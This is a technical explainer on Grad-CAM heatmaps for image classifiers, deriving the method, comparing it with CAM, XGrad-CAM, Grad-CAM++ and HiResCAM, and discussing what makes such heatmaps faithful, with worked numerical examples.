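# Improving the accuracy and faithfulness of Grad-CAM heatmaps for convolutional networks

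## How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap, and what it means for one to be faithful

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier. Given a photograph and a class, such as "tiger cat", it returns a heatmap, a coloured overlay whose warm areas should mark the parts of the photograph that raised the classifier's score for that class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, then the standard networks for recognizing images. It runs the network forwards once and part of the way backwards, and needs no retraining.

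A Grad-CAM heatmap can highlight parts of an image that the network did not use and miss parts that it did. Both errors come from specific steps in the calculation, which is short enough to do by hand on a small example.

### From pixels to a class score

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer slides small filters, often 3×3, across that grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under a filter by the filter's weights, which are learned in training, and adds up the products. A large sum means the patch resembles the pattern the filter matches, such as an edge at a certain angle. The network then usually applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

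Each filter gives the layer one channel, or learned detector. A channel's feature map is the grid of its responses across the image, written $A^k$ for channel $k$, where $A^k_{ij}$ is the response in row $i$ and column $j$. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes a feature map as a map of where one visual pattern is present.

The next convolutional layer takes the whole stack of feature maps, so its filters match combinations of the patterns found by the previous layer. Pooling steps between the layers shrink the grid. VGG-16, a 2014 network used throughout the Grad-CAM literature, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells at its last convolutional layer, or about 100,000 numbers. The remaining layers convert these into a class score $y^c$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function then converts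 the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

In VGG-16 those remaining layers are fully connected. Every output depends on every input through a separate weight, and the layout of the image is lost. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore compute their heatmap from the last convolutional layer. They expect its channels to respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, while its grid still roughly corresponds to places in the picture.

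Finally, Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each response $A^k_{ij}$, which is the rate at which the score changes when that response changes a little and all the others in the layer stay fixed. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the response by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes the gradients for all 100,000 responses in one backward pass.

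### The calculation

Grad-CAM starts with an ordinary forward pass, which yields the feature maps and the class scores. The user picks a class $c$, and a backward pass from $y^c$ yields a gradient for every position of every feature map. The method then averages the gradients of each channel over all $Z$ positions of the grid ($Z$ is 196 on a 14 by 14 grid):

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

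The result, $\alpha_k^c$, is the channel weight: a single number for the whole feature map. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its channel weight, adds the products cell by cell, and applies a ReLU to the sum:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

$L^c$ has the size of the feature maps, which for VGG-16 is 14 by 14, or 196 values. To lay it over the photograph, software enlarges it to the size of the image, typically by bilinear interpolation, which computes each pixel as a weighted average of the nearest cells. Each cell of the VGG-16 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the smooth contours of a published heatmap come from the interpolation.

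In *Grad-CAM*, a short companion to the longer paper, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) mention a further step, normalizing the map for display. This usually means rescaling its values to run from 0 to 1. Places within one map can still be compared, but rescaling removes the absolute size of the values. A map whose highest value is 0.02 and one whose highest value is 20 both come out with a bright red peak.

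In a toy example, a network has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. The first channel detects cat ears and has a response of 8 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. The second detects wheels and has a response of 4 in the bottom right cell and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cat score is 0.5 at every position of the ear map and −0.25 at every position of the wheel map. The channel weights are therefore 0.5 and −0.25, and the weighted sum is 4 in the top left cell, −1 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The ReLU sets the −1 to 0, so the heatmap highlights only the top left cell, where the ears are.

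Selvaraju and colleagues added this last ReLU to keep only the features that raise the class's score. They argue that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they left the ReLU out, the share of test images on which a box drawn from the heatmap failed to locate the object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. These are good reasons to use the ReLU for finding the cat, but weaker ones for explaining the score, because the wheel lowered the score in the toy case and the heatmap doesn't show that. The discarded part is easy to recover. Selvaraju and colleagues also draw maps with the sign of every gradient flipped, which show exactly the cells that the ReLU had set to zero, but few users look at them.

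Grad-CAM also applies the ReLU only after summing over channels. If a positively weighted channel and a negatively weighted one respond in the same cell, they partly or wholly cancel in the sum. A cold cell can therefore mean either that nothing there mattered or that strong evidence for the class was offset by equally strong evidence against it.

### The older method inside Grad-CAM

The form of the second equation comes from class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou and colleagues had published a year earlier. CAM works only on what may be called a GAP network, where GAP stands for global average pooling. Such a network averages each feature map of the last convolutional layer over all positions and feeds the averages to a single linear layer. If $w_k^c$ is the linear layer's weight from channel $k$ to class $c$, the class score is

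$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}^k\right)$$

Both operations are sums, so their order does not matter, and swapping them gives

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\left(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\right)$$

The expression in brackets has one value per cell, and those values are the CAM heatmap. The score is their average, so each cell's value is its contribution to the score, up to the factor $1/Z$. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum, which removes the factor.) This decomposition is exact, but it leaves out the bias, a constant that linear layers usually add to each score. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, saying it had almost no effect on accuracy.

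On such a network, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM except for the ReLU. Differentiating the first of the two expressions shows that the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to $A_{ij}^k$ is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position. The average over positions is therefore also $w_k^c/Z$, so Grad-CAM's weight $\alpha_k^c$ is CAM's weight $w_k^c$ divided by the constant $Z$. Normalizing the map for display removes this constant.

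The toy network fits this description with $w = 2$ for ears and $w = -1$ for wheels. The averages of its feature maps are 2 and 1, so the cat score is $2 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 3$. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM cells are 4 and −1, which also add up to 3. After the ReLU, they add up to 4. The ReLU therefore breaks conservation, the property that the values of the map add up to the class score, or to the difference between that score and some baseline.

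CAM's exactness required changes to the network that made it less accurate. To use CAM on VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, the averaging step and a linear layer, then train the result further on 1.3 million images. The share of images the network misclassified rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. On AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and reversing most of that increase took two extra convolutional layers. The heatmap also explained the rebuilt network rather than the original, so it was of little use to someone already using the original.

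Grad-CAM works without rebuilding the network, which accounts for much of its popularity. But CAM's proof that the map divides the score among cells does not carry over to networks with several fully connected layers, because there the gradient differs from position to position and from image to image, and the two sums can no longer be swapped. Selvaraju and colleagues call the channel weight a "partial linearization" of the layers above, meaning that it treats them as linear near the given image. The quality of that approximation depends on the network and the image. Many later networks, including the widely used ResNet family, end in global average pooling and a linear layer, so the CAM derivation holds unchanged for their last convolutional layer.

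### Faithfulness, plausibility and localization

Whether a heatmap is good depends on what one wants from it, and the literature has often conflated three different standards. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows how they differ. Someone trains a classifier to detect tumours in X-rays, and every tumour image in the training data has a small cross at the bottom. The classifier learns to respond to the cross, a spurious cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. A correct heatmap for this classifier is red on the cross and blue over the tumour, and a doctor who sees it will probably conclude that the heatmap is wrong.

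The heatmap is faithful, which means that it reflects what the network computed. It is not plausible, because it disagrees with what a knowledgeable person would mark as relevant. It also fails at localization, which measures whether the warm area matches an annotator's outline of the object or lesion named by the label. An unfaithful heatmap that put its red patch on the tumour would pass on plausibility and localization, but it would hide a dangerous fault. A heatmap can also be plausible but localize poorly. A doctor may well accept one that covers an entire lung, even though it does little to show where in the lung the tumour is.

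Real classifiers behave like the invented one. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using methods that other groups had recently published. Their saliency maps (heatmaps of the regions that contribute most to a prediction) often highlighted the laterality markers, the small labels that show which side of the body is which. The style of these markers differed between the source of the positive images and the source of the negative ones. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. Putting the positive image's marker on the negative image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, the opposite swap lowered them, and the effect was significantly larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size. The heatmaps alone could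 have highlighted the markers in error, and the swap ruled that out.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people, even experts, cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They can only judge whether it convinces them. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human-made reference labels for the same reason. Such labels encode what the model ought to have used, but an explanation method should work on wrong predictions as well as right ones. The paper is about language-processing models, but its argument also applies to images.

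Medical papers still report expert ratings of this kind. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 chest X-ray study, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5 and noted attention to artifacts in 9% of them. The study correctly calls this score plausibility. But all 100 maps came from images that the network had classified correctly, and a heatmap can score high even if the network used something other than what the map highlights.

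Localization scores have a similar weakness, as an experiment in the original Grad-CAM paper shows. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced every gradient with its absolute value before averaging. This removes the difference between a feature that raises the class score and one that lowers it, so the resulting heatmap is hard to defend as an account of what the network computed. The localization error still fell slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%. As they point out, most of the test images contain only one class of object, so confusing evidence for and against a class does little harm to localization. They tested faithfulness separately, by comparing the heatmaps with the effect of masking patches of the image.

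### How faithful is faithful enough

A heatmap compresses a calculation with millions of steps into 196 numbers, so it loses information. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a perfectly faithful explanation would be a full description of the network, which nobody could read. They ask only for local faithfulness, meaning accuracy for the given image and its near neighbours. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that it is unproductive to ask whether an explanation is faithful or not. They reason that any explanation is an approximation, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails, and papers that present such counterexamples prove less than they seem to. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input.

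A heatmap can be partly faithful, as an example from radiology shows. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify the hospital system that a chest X-ray came from, and drew CAM heatmaps for it on a 7 by 7 grid. Their published maps show a bright spot on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token was a strong cue, but in a sample of 100 images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells each carried enough evidence to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. To make the token stand out, Zech and colleagues had to subtract the scores of the competing hospital systems and then the mean of the map. The bright spot correctly marks the strongest evidence but leaves out most of the rest, so covering the token would very likely not stop the network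 from recognizing the hospital system.

Heatmaps in general also assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. It holds for the last step of a GAP network, where the score is an average over cells. It may not hold for fully connected layers, which can give a high score to a beak and a wing together and almost nothing to either alone. In that case, there is no obviously right way to divide the score between the two places.

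### Where error enters

A heatmap can become less faithful at five points in the calculation, and a refinement that fixes one may not fix the others.

Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, which is one reasonable choice among several. The original paper justifies this choice mainly by its agreement with CAM. Outside GAP networks, a channel's total in the map may not equal the change in the score when that channel is set to zero.

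Averaging the gradients also discards their positions. Suppose a channel has a gradient of +1 throughout the left half of the grid and −1 throughout the right half. The average is zero, so the channel contributes nothing to the heatmap, even though it raised the score on one side and lowered it on the other.

The gradients themselves are another source of error, because they measure the score's slope at only one point. Suppose the score rises by 1 as a response goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a response of 5, the gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the response no weight, even though the score would be 1 lower without it. This is called saturation. Gradients can also be noisy, differing noticeably between two nearly identical images. Averaging gradients over many inputs can reduce both problems. Another option is to drop gradients and measure how the score changes when a channel is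 removed or isolated.

The choice of score matters even when everything else works. If fur raises the "cat" and "dog" scores by the same amount, a heatmap of the "cat" score will show fur even when only the ears put "cat" ahead of "dog".

The last step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the image. The result lacks detail, since small cues disappear inside a cell. When *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) compared Grad-CAM with a finer, pixel-level gradient method on the same classifier, the finer maps also picked out monitor wires, tubes and annotations. Enlarging the grid also assumes that each cell responds to the patch of image directly beneath it. *FAME* (2026) tested this on face-recognition networks of different depths. In the shallowest network, cells drew on fairly fixed local areas, but in the two deeper ones, cells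 in the top row of the grid drew much of their information from the middle of the face. An enlarged heatmap would therefore colour the forehead for something the network had detected nearer the nose.

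## Deriving the channel weights from axioms

Grad-CAM weights each channel by the plain average of its gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues support this choice by proving that it reproduces CAM on GAP networks. But on such a network, every position in a channel has the same gradient, so the median, the maximum or any weighted average would reproduce CAM just as well. The proof is therefore not a reason to prefer the plain average. On VGG-16, where gradients differ from position to position, the alternatives give different heatmaps.

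One way to choose the channel weights is to specify what they should achieve and then solve for them. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* and called the resulting method XGrad-CAM.

### Conservation and sensitivity

Let $w_k$ be whatever weight a CAM method gives to channel $k$. Before the final ReLU, the map has the value $\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$ in each cell. Conservation requires these values to add up to the class score:

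$$y^c = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

Sensitivity looks at one channel at a time. Write $y^c_{\setminus k}$ for the score the network gives after someone sets the whole feature map of channel $k$ to zero and leaves the other channels alone. For every channel, Fu and colleagues require

$$y^c - y^c_{\setminus k} = \sum_{i,j} w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the channel's values in the map. If removing a channel that detects ears lowers the cat score by 6, that channel's values should add up to 6.

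Other papers use "sensitivity" for a weaker condition. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which Fu and colleagues cite for the axiom, requires only that a feature get a non-zero share of the attribution if changing it alone changes the prediction. The version for CAM methods also fixes the size of that share.

The two requirements can contradict each other. Suppose a score is 10 when a beak channel and a wing channel both respond, and 0 otherwise. Removing either channel lowers the score by 10, so sensitivity gives each a total of 10. The map then adds up to 20, twice what conservation allows. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats both as cases of one requirement, that the shares of any group of $n$ features should add up to the effect of removing the whole group. With $n = 1$ this is sensitivity, and with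 all features in the group it is conservation, measured from the score that remains when all features are removed. The paper proves that the methods it compares meet the requirement for every $n$ only where the model behaves linearly.

Fu and colleagues therefore look for the weights that violate the two axioms least. They add up the violations and minimize

$$\phi(w)=\Big|\,y^c-\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_kA^k_{ij}\Big| + \sum_k\Big|\,y^c-y^c_{\setminus k}-\sum_{i,j}w_kA^k_{ij}\Big|$$

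They also list two axioms that they leave aside because gradient-based CAM methods generally break them. Continuity requires nearly identical explanations for nearly identical images. Implementation invariance requires the same explanation for any two networks that compute the same function, which a method can't guarantee if its map depends on the choice of layer.

### The score as gradient times activation

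Minimizing $\phi$ requires an expression for the class score in terms of the feature maps. For a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs and pooling, Fu and colleagues prove that, at any layer,

$$y^c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij} + \varepsilon$$

The term $\varepsilon$ comes from the biases of the later layers. It is the sum, over all units in those layers, of each unit's bias times the gradient of the class score with respect to that unit.

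The proof works down from the top of the network. For a given image, a ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, and max pooling passes on one of its inputs. Both amount to multiplying by ones and zeros. Convolutional and fully connected layers multiply by learned weights and add a bias. Every unit is therefore a sum of its inputs, each times the local gradient, plus a bias. For the class score itself, this is already the identity at the layer just below. Now replace each response in that layer with its own sum over the layer beneath. The chain rule merges the two sets of gradients into one, and the new biases, each multiplied by the score's gradient at its unit, join $\varepsilon$. Repeating the step leads down to the layer of interest. The code that Fu and colleagues released includes a script that checks the identity on any image and class. (Networks with smooth activation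 functions, such as GELU, have no exact split of this kind.)

Substituting the identity into $\phi$ turns the sensitivity violation of channel $k$ into

$$\Big|\sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}-w_k\Big)A^k_{ij}+\zeta_k\Big|$$

Here $\zeta_k$ collects the side effects of removing the channel: the changes this causes in the other channels' gradients, and hence in their sums, and in $\varepsilon$. The conservation violation has the same form, summed over channels, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\zeta_k$. Fu and colleagues drop both leftover terms, which the weights cannot influence directly. What remains is zero when

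$$w_k=\frac{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\,\dfrac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}}{\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}}$$

This is the XGrad-CAM weight, an average of the channel's gradients in which each position counts in proportion to the channel's response there. Grad-CAM counts all positions equally, including those where the channel detected nothing. The gradient at such a position shows how the class score would change if the channel began to respond there, which is irrelevant to what its actual responses contributed. The change takes two lines of code, and adding one millionth to the denominator prevents division by zero when a channel responds nowhere.

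The value of the derivation depends on how small the dropped terms are. Fu and colleagues measured them on 1,000 images at the last spatial layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception v3 and ResNet-101, and found them small on average. In the shallow layers of VGG-16, $\varepsilon$ was large, so the argument supports XGrad-CAM only near a network's output. In a footnote to a later revision, they add that $\zeta_k$ can be large relative to a channel's own effect, though usually for channels whose removal hardly changes the score.

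A small average can also hide individual failures, such as saturation. A ReLU network can compute the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$, which levels off at 1 as the response $a$ increases. Once $a$ is above 1, $\varepsilon$ equals the whole score, so XGrad-CAM gives the channel zero weight, as Grad-CAM does. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) keeps the bias terms and builds an attribution method on them.

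### A two-channel example

The difference between the two averages is easiest to see where the dropped terms vanish. Take two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, followed by one linear layer without a bias. The responses $A$ and gradients $G$ are

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}8&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

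Multiplying responses by gradients gives channel 1 a contribution of $8-1-1=6$ and channel 2 a contribution of $-3$, so the class score is 3. Removing channel 1 would lower the score from 3 to −3, and removing channel 2 would raise it from 3 to 6. By the sensitivity axiom, the channel totals should be 6 and −3.

The plain averages of the gradients are 0 for channel 1 and 1 for channel 2. XGrad-CAM's weights are $6/10=0.6$ and $-3/3=-1$. Before the ReLU, the two maps are

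$$\text{Grad-CAM: }\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{XGrad-CAM: }\begin{pmatrix}4.8&-2.4\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM gives channel 1 a weight of zero because the channel's positive and negative gradients cancel. It gives channel 2 a positive weight, which is the wrong sign. That channel is active in only one cell, where its gradient is −1, but the gradients of 2, 2 and 1 in the inactive cells outweigh it. The heatmap is therefore red in the top right cell, which lowered the score by 4, and blank in the top left cell, which raised it by 8.

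Both maps sum to 3, so conservation alone does not show Grad-CAM's error. It constrains only the total, and here a shortfall of 6 in one channel offsets an excess of 6 in the other. Sensitivity does show the error, because it requires channel totals of 6 and −3. XGrad-CAM produces these totals, while Grad-CAM produces 0 and 3.

XGrad-CAM's map isn't fully correct either. Its bottom right cell is slightly positive, although the response there lowered the score by 1. Channel 1 raises the score in one place and lowers it in others, and a single weight can't represent both effects. HiResCAM avoids this problem by keeping a separate gradient for every position.

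### Other routes to the same weight

General work on attribution, where the features are usually a model's inputs, also leads to gradient times activation. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, on a smooth enough model, any method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity gives each feature its gradient times its value, plus a remainder. Linearity means that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. This result makes it seem less likely that the form of XGrad-CAM is specific to one derivation. The same paper warns that the known flaws of gradient times input, such as a tendency to act like an edge detector, may carry over to every method of this family.

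A second way to derive the weights uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which gives each player the average amount it adds to a payoff across all the orders in which the players could join. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) treats the grid positions as players and the network's output as the payoff. Under a linear approximation of the network around the image, a position adds the same amount in every order, equal to the sum over channels of its gradient times its response.

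Grad-CAM averages the gradients, which departs from these shares on most networks. Cai defends averaging by arguing that gradients can be noisy or vanish, while feature maps reliably keep the layout of the image, so multiplying a whole map by one number preserves more of its content. This supports using one number per channel but does not show that it should be the plain average, since XGrad-CAM leaves the feature maps just as intact.

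*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) instead treats the channels as the players and derives the channel weights from their Shapley values. Under Cai's linear approximation, each channel's Shapley value is the sum of the products of its gradients and responses, which is the same as its channel total in XGrad-CAM.

### Tests on VGG-16

Fu and colleagues measured how much each method violates the axioms at the last spatial layer of VGG-16, using the ImageNet validation images. For each image, they explained the network's top predicted class. The conservation error is the difference between the class score and the sum of the heatmap, as a fraction of the class score.

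The definition of the sensitivity error changed between versions of the paper. The August 2020 version defines it as the average gap per channel in raw score units, which is hard to judge without knowing how large the channels' effects are. The later revision divides the summed gaps by the summed effects of removing the channels. The resulting figures are about ten times larger, but XGrad-CAM's error is a little over a quarter of Grad-CAM's under either definition.

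| Measure on VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | XGrad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation error (both versions) | 0.303 | 0.051 | far above 1 |
| Sensitivity error, August 2020 | 0.030 | 0.008 | far above 1 |
| Sensitivity error, later revision | 0.313 | 0.085 | far above 1 |
| Confidence drop (higher is better) | 0.469 | 0.491 | 0.494 |
| Class discrimination (higher is better) | 0.709 | 0.702 | 0.308 |

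XGrad-CAM's map adds up, by construction, to the sum of gradient times activation, so its gap to the class score is exactly $\varepsilon$ and its sensitivity gaps are exactly the $\zeta_k$. Its low errors, 0.051 and 0.085, therefore measure the two dropped terms and confirm that they are small in this layer of VGG-16, but they are not independent evidence that its maps are faithful. Grad-CAM's errors are more informative because they show that the choice of average matters on this network. Its channel totals differ from the true effects of removing the channels by nearly a third of the size of those effects.

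Fu and colleagues also measured the confidence drop. They took the 20% of pixels with the highest values in each heatmap, blended them towards the mean colour in proportion to those values, and recorded the relative fall in the predicted class's probability. Masking with a better map should hide more of what the network used and so cause a larger fall. XGrad-CAM beat Grad-CAM by 0.022, a modest gain next to its improvement on the axioms. Grad-CAM++, which violates both axioms badly, scored highest. Ablation-CAM, which sets its weights by removing each channel and so has no sensitivity error, came in between at 0.484 and took 0.735 seconds per image instead of 0.021. In these results, satisfying the axioms better does not reliably produce a larger confidence drop. Either the axioms miss something that matters for the image regions or the masking test is too coarse to detect the difference.

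### Why the gain vanishes on GAP networks

None of this makes a difference at the last convolutional layer of a GAP network, because each channel's gradient is the same at every position there, so both ways of averaging return the same number. Fu and colleagues prove that XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM, like Grad-CAM, reproduce the CAM heatmap at that layer, up to a constant factor. They give ResNet-101 and Inception v3 as examples of such networks.

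Swapping Grad-CAM for XGrad-CAM on the last layer of a ResNet therefore changes nothing. The two methods differ at earlier layers, but the dropped terms grow the earlier the layer is, so the derivation gives less support for XGrad-CAM there. XGrad-CAM is mainly worth using on networks like VGG-16, which have several fully connected layers after the last feature maps.

### Grad-CAM++ and positive gradients

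Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) had already changed the weights for a different reason. In *Grad-CAM++* they observe that Grad-CAM often misses some objects when a photograph shows several of the same class, and often marks only part of a single object. They trace this to how large an area a channel responds in. In their illustration, three feature maps of 80 cells each contain patterns that fill 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively. Response and gradient are both 1 in the filled cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller patterns nearly disappear from the map.

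By the standard of the axioms this is a real error, since each filled cell has the same gradient and the same response. XGrad-CAM would correct it: its weights are 15/15, 4/4 and 2/2. Grad-CAM++ uses a different formula,

$$w_k=\sum_{i,j}\beta^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

The ReLU discards negative gradients, and the position weight $\beta^k_{ij}$ determines how much each remaining one counts. To find the position weights, Chattopadhyay and colleagues start from the conservation equation, differentiate it twice and assume that the final output is the exponential of the class score. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, simplify the result to

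$$\beta^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+\dfrac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

wherever the gradient is not zero. Applied to the three patterns, this formula gives weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The small patterns still fade, but much less than in Grad-CAM.

The published gains were substantial on the networks of the time. On ImageNet with VGG-16, Average Drop (the mean percentage of confidence lost when the network is given only what the heatmap reveals) fell from 46.56 with Grad-CAM to 36.84 with Grad-CAM++. It fell from 82.86 to 62.75 on AlexNet, but only from 30.36 to 28.90 on ResNet-50. Another measure worsened on Pascal VOC 2007, whose photographs often show several kinds of object. With VGG-16, the share of images for which the revealed part raised the network's confidence fell from 21.43% to 18.96%.

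In a test of plausibility, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also asked 13 people with no background in the field to choose the map that best described the object in each of 250 images. Grad-CAM++ collected 109.69 points and Grad-CAM 56.08, with the rest going to "same". A larger warm area reveals more of the image, which might by itself raise the scores, so they compared the methods again with equal areas revealed. Grad-CAM++ did as well or better throughout.

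The ResNet-50 result shows why such scores should be interpreted with caution. In a GAP network like ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU decomposes the class score exactly, apart from the bias. Grad-CAM++ removes every channel whose gradient is negative, which discards true evidence against the class, yet its Average Drop is slightly better than Grad-CAM's.

Fu and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ fails both axioms, with errors far above 1. This is partly because Grad-CAM++ sums gradients where Grad-CAM averages them, which on a grid of 196 cells is enough to make the weights many times larger. Rescaling the map for display would remove the excess, but the weights would still almost never be negative. A channel that lowers the score can therefore rarely get the negative total that sensitivity requires. In the two-channel example, averaging only the positive gradients gives weights of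 0.5 and 1.25, with the larger weight going to the channel that lowers the score by 3 points.

The loss of signs shows up when a photograph contains two kinds of object. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on Pascal VOC 2007 and chose 100 images with exactly two classes in each. They combined every heatmap with a sharper pixel-level gradient map and asked five people which class it highlighted. The people could also answer "both" or "none", which counted as wrong. They were right about 71% of the time for Grad-CAM and 70% for XGrad-CAM, but only 31% for Grad-CAM++. Five judges are few, and Fu and colleagues call the test subjective, but the gap is large and has an obvious cause. A channel that detects dogs may lower the cat score overall but still have a few positive gradients, which are enough for Grad-CAM++ to include the dog in the cat's heatmap. The confidence-drop test cannot detect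 this fault because ImageNet photographs usually show only one class.

### What the position weights contribute

Lerma and Lucas question whether the position weights do anything useful, and they object first to how the weights are derived. The conservation equation gives one condition per class, but there is one unknown for every position in every channel, about 100,000 in VGG-16, so the equation has infinitely many solutions. The derivation reaches a single solution by treating the position weights as constants during differentiation, although they depend on the responses. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x=x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha=2x$, when the answer is $\alpha=x$. The exponential is also arbitrary, because multiplying the class score by any positive constant before taking the exponential would be equally legitimate and would produce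 different position weights.

Lerma and Lucas also examined the values the formula produces, since a formula with a faulty derivation might still work. For a sample image at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the position weights were mostly between 0.48 and 0.53, because the second term in the denominator is usually small next to 2. The same pattern held across 10,000 photographs. If the position weights are all about one half, Grad-CAM++ reduces to averaging the positive gradients, up to a constant that rescaling removes. The patterns of 15, 4 and 2 cells then get weights in the ratio 15 to 4 to 2 again, which is the problem that motivated Grad-CAM++. Position weights far from one half don't fix this, since they occur when the denominator is close to zero. The most extreme were about −1.4 million and 560,000, which Lerma and Lucas attribute to numerical instability.

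They then compared the methods on 4,219 images that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. They multiplied each image by its heatmap and recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class. With gradients of the class score, Grad-CAM++ kept 1.24 times as much probability as Grad-CAM, and simply averaging the positive gradients kept 1.16 times as much. With gradients of the softmax probability, the figures were 1.27 and 1.25. Most of the advantage on this test therefore comes from discarding negative gradients. Similarly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found that when they kept the position weights but included negative gradients, their method did worse than plain Grad-CAM on all three of their measures.

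The equivalence is looser for single images than the title of Lerma and Lucas's paper suggests. With gradients of the class score, the ratio between Grad-CAM++ and the simpler method typically varied by a factor of about 1.5 from image to image, around an average of 1.06. With softmax gradients, the two methods were nearly indistinguishable.

Lerma and Lucas also found that some software called simply "Grad-CAM" averages only the positive gradients. A user who needs a heatmap that distinguishes a cat from the dog beside it should check how the code computes the weights.

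## Keeping the gradient at each position

Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM average a channel's gradients differently, but both produce one weight per channel. Multiplying a feature map by one weight can strengthen, weaken or invert the whole map, but can't change the pattern within it. If a channel responds twice as strongly in one cell as in another, its contribution to the heatmap is twice as large there, whatever the later layers did with the two responses. If one response raised the score and the other lowered it, any single weight misrepresents the effect of at least one of them.

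The problem is especially clear in image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel and a user may want to know why it labelled one particular car. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau point out in *Seg-XRes-CAM* that the top left corner of an image probably has no effect on how the network labels a region in the bottom right corner. The segmentation version of Grad-CAM still gives each channel the same weight in both corners.

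### HiResCAM

The obvious remedy is to skip the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each response by its own gradient and only then add up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

HiResCAM needs the same forward and backward passes as Grad-CAM. For display, it also ends by applying a ReLU and rescaling the heatmap to between 0 and 1.

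In the two-channel example, multiplying responses by gradients cell by cell gives

$$\text{channel 1: }\begin{pmatrix}8&-1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{channel 2: }\begin{pmatrix}0&-3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{HiResCAM: }\begin{pmatrix}8&-4\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The HiResCAM cells add up to 3, the class score. XGrad-CAM's map for this example (4.8, −2.4, 0 and 0.6) also satisfies both axioms, but its bottom-right cell is +0.6, while the true contribution there is −1.

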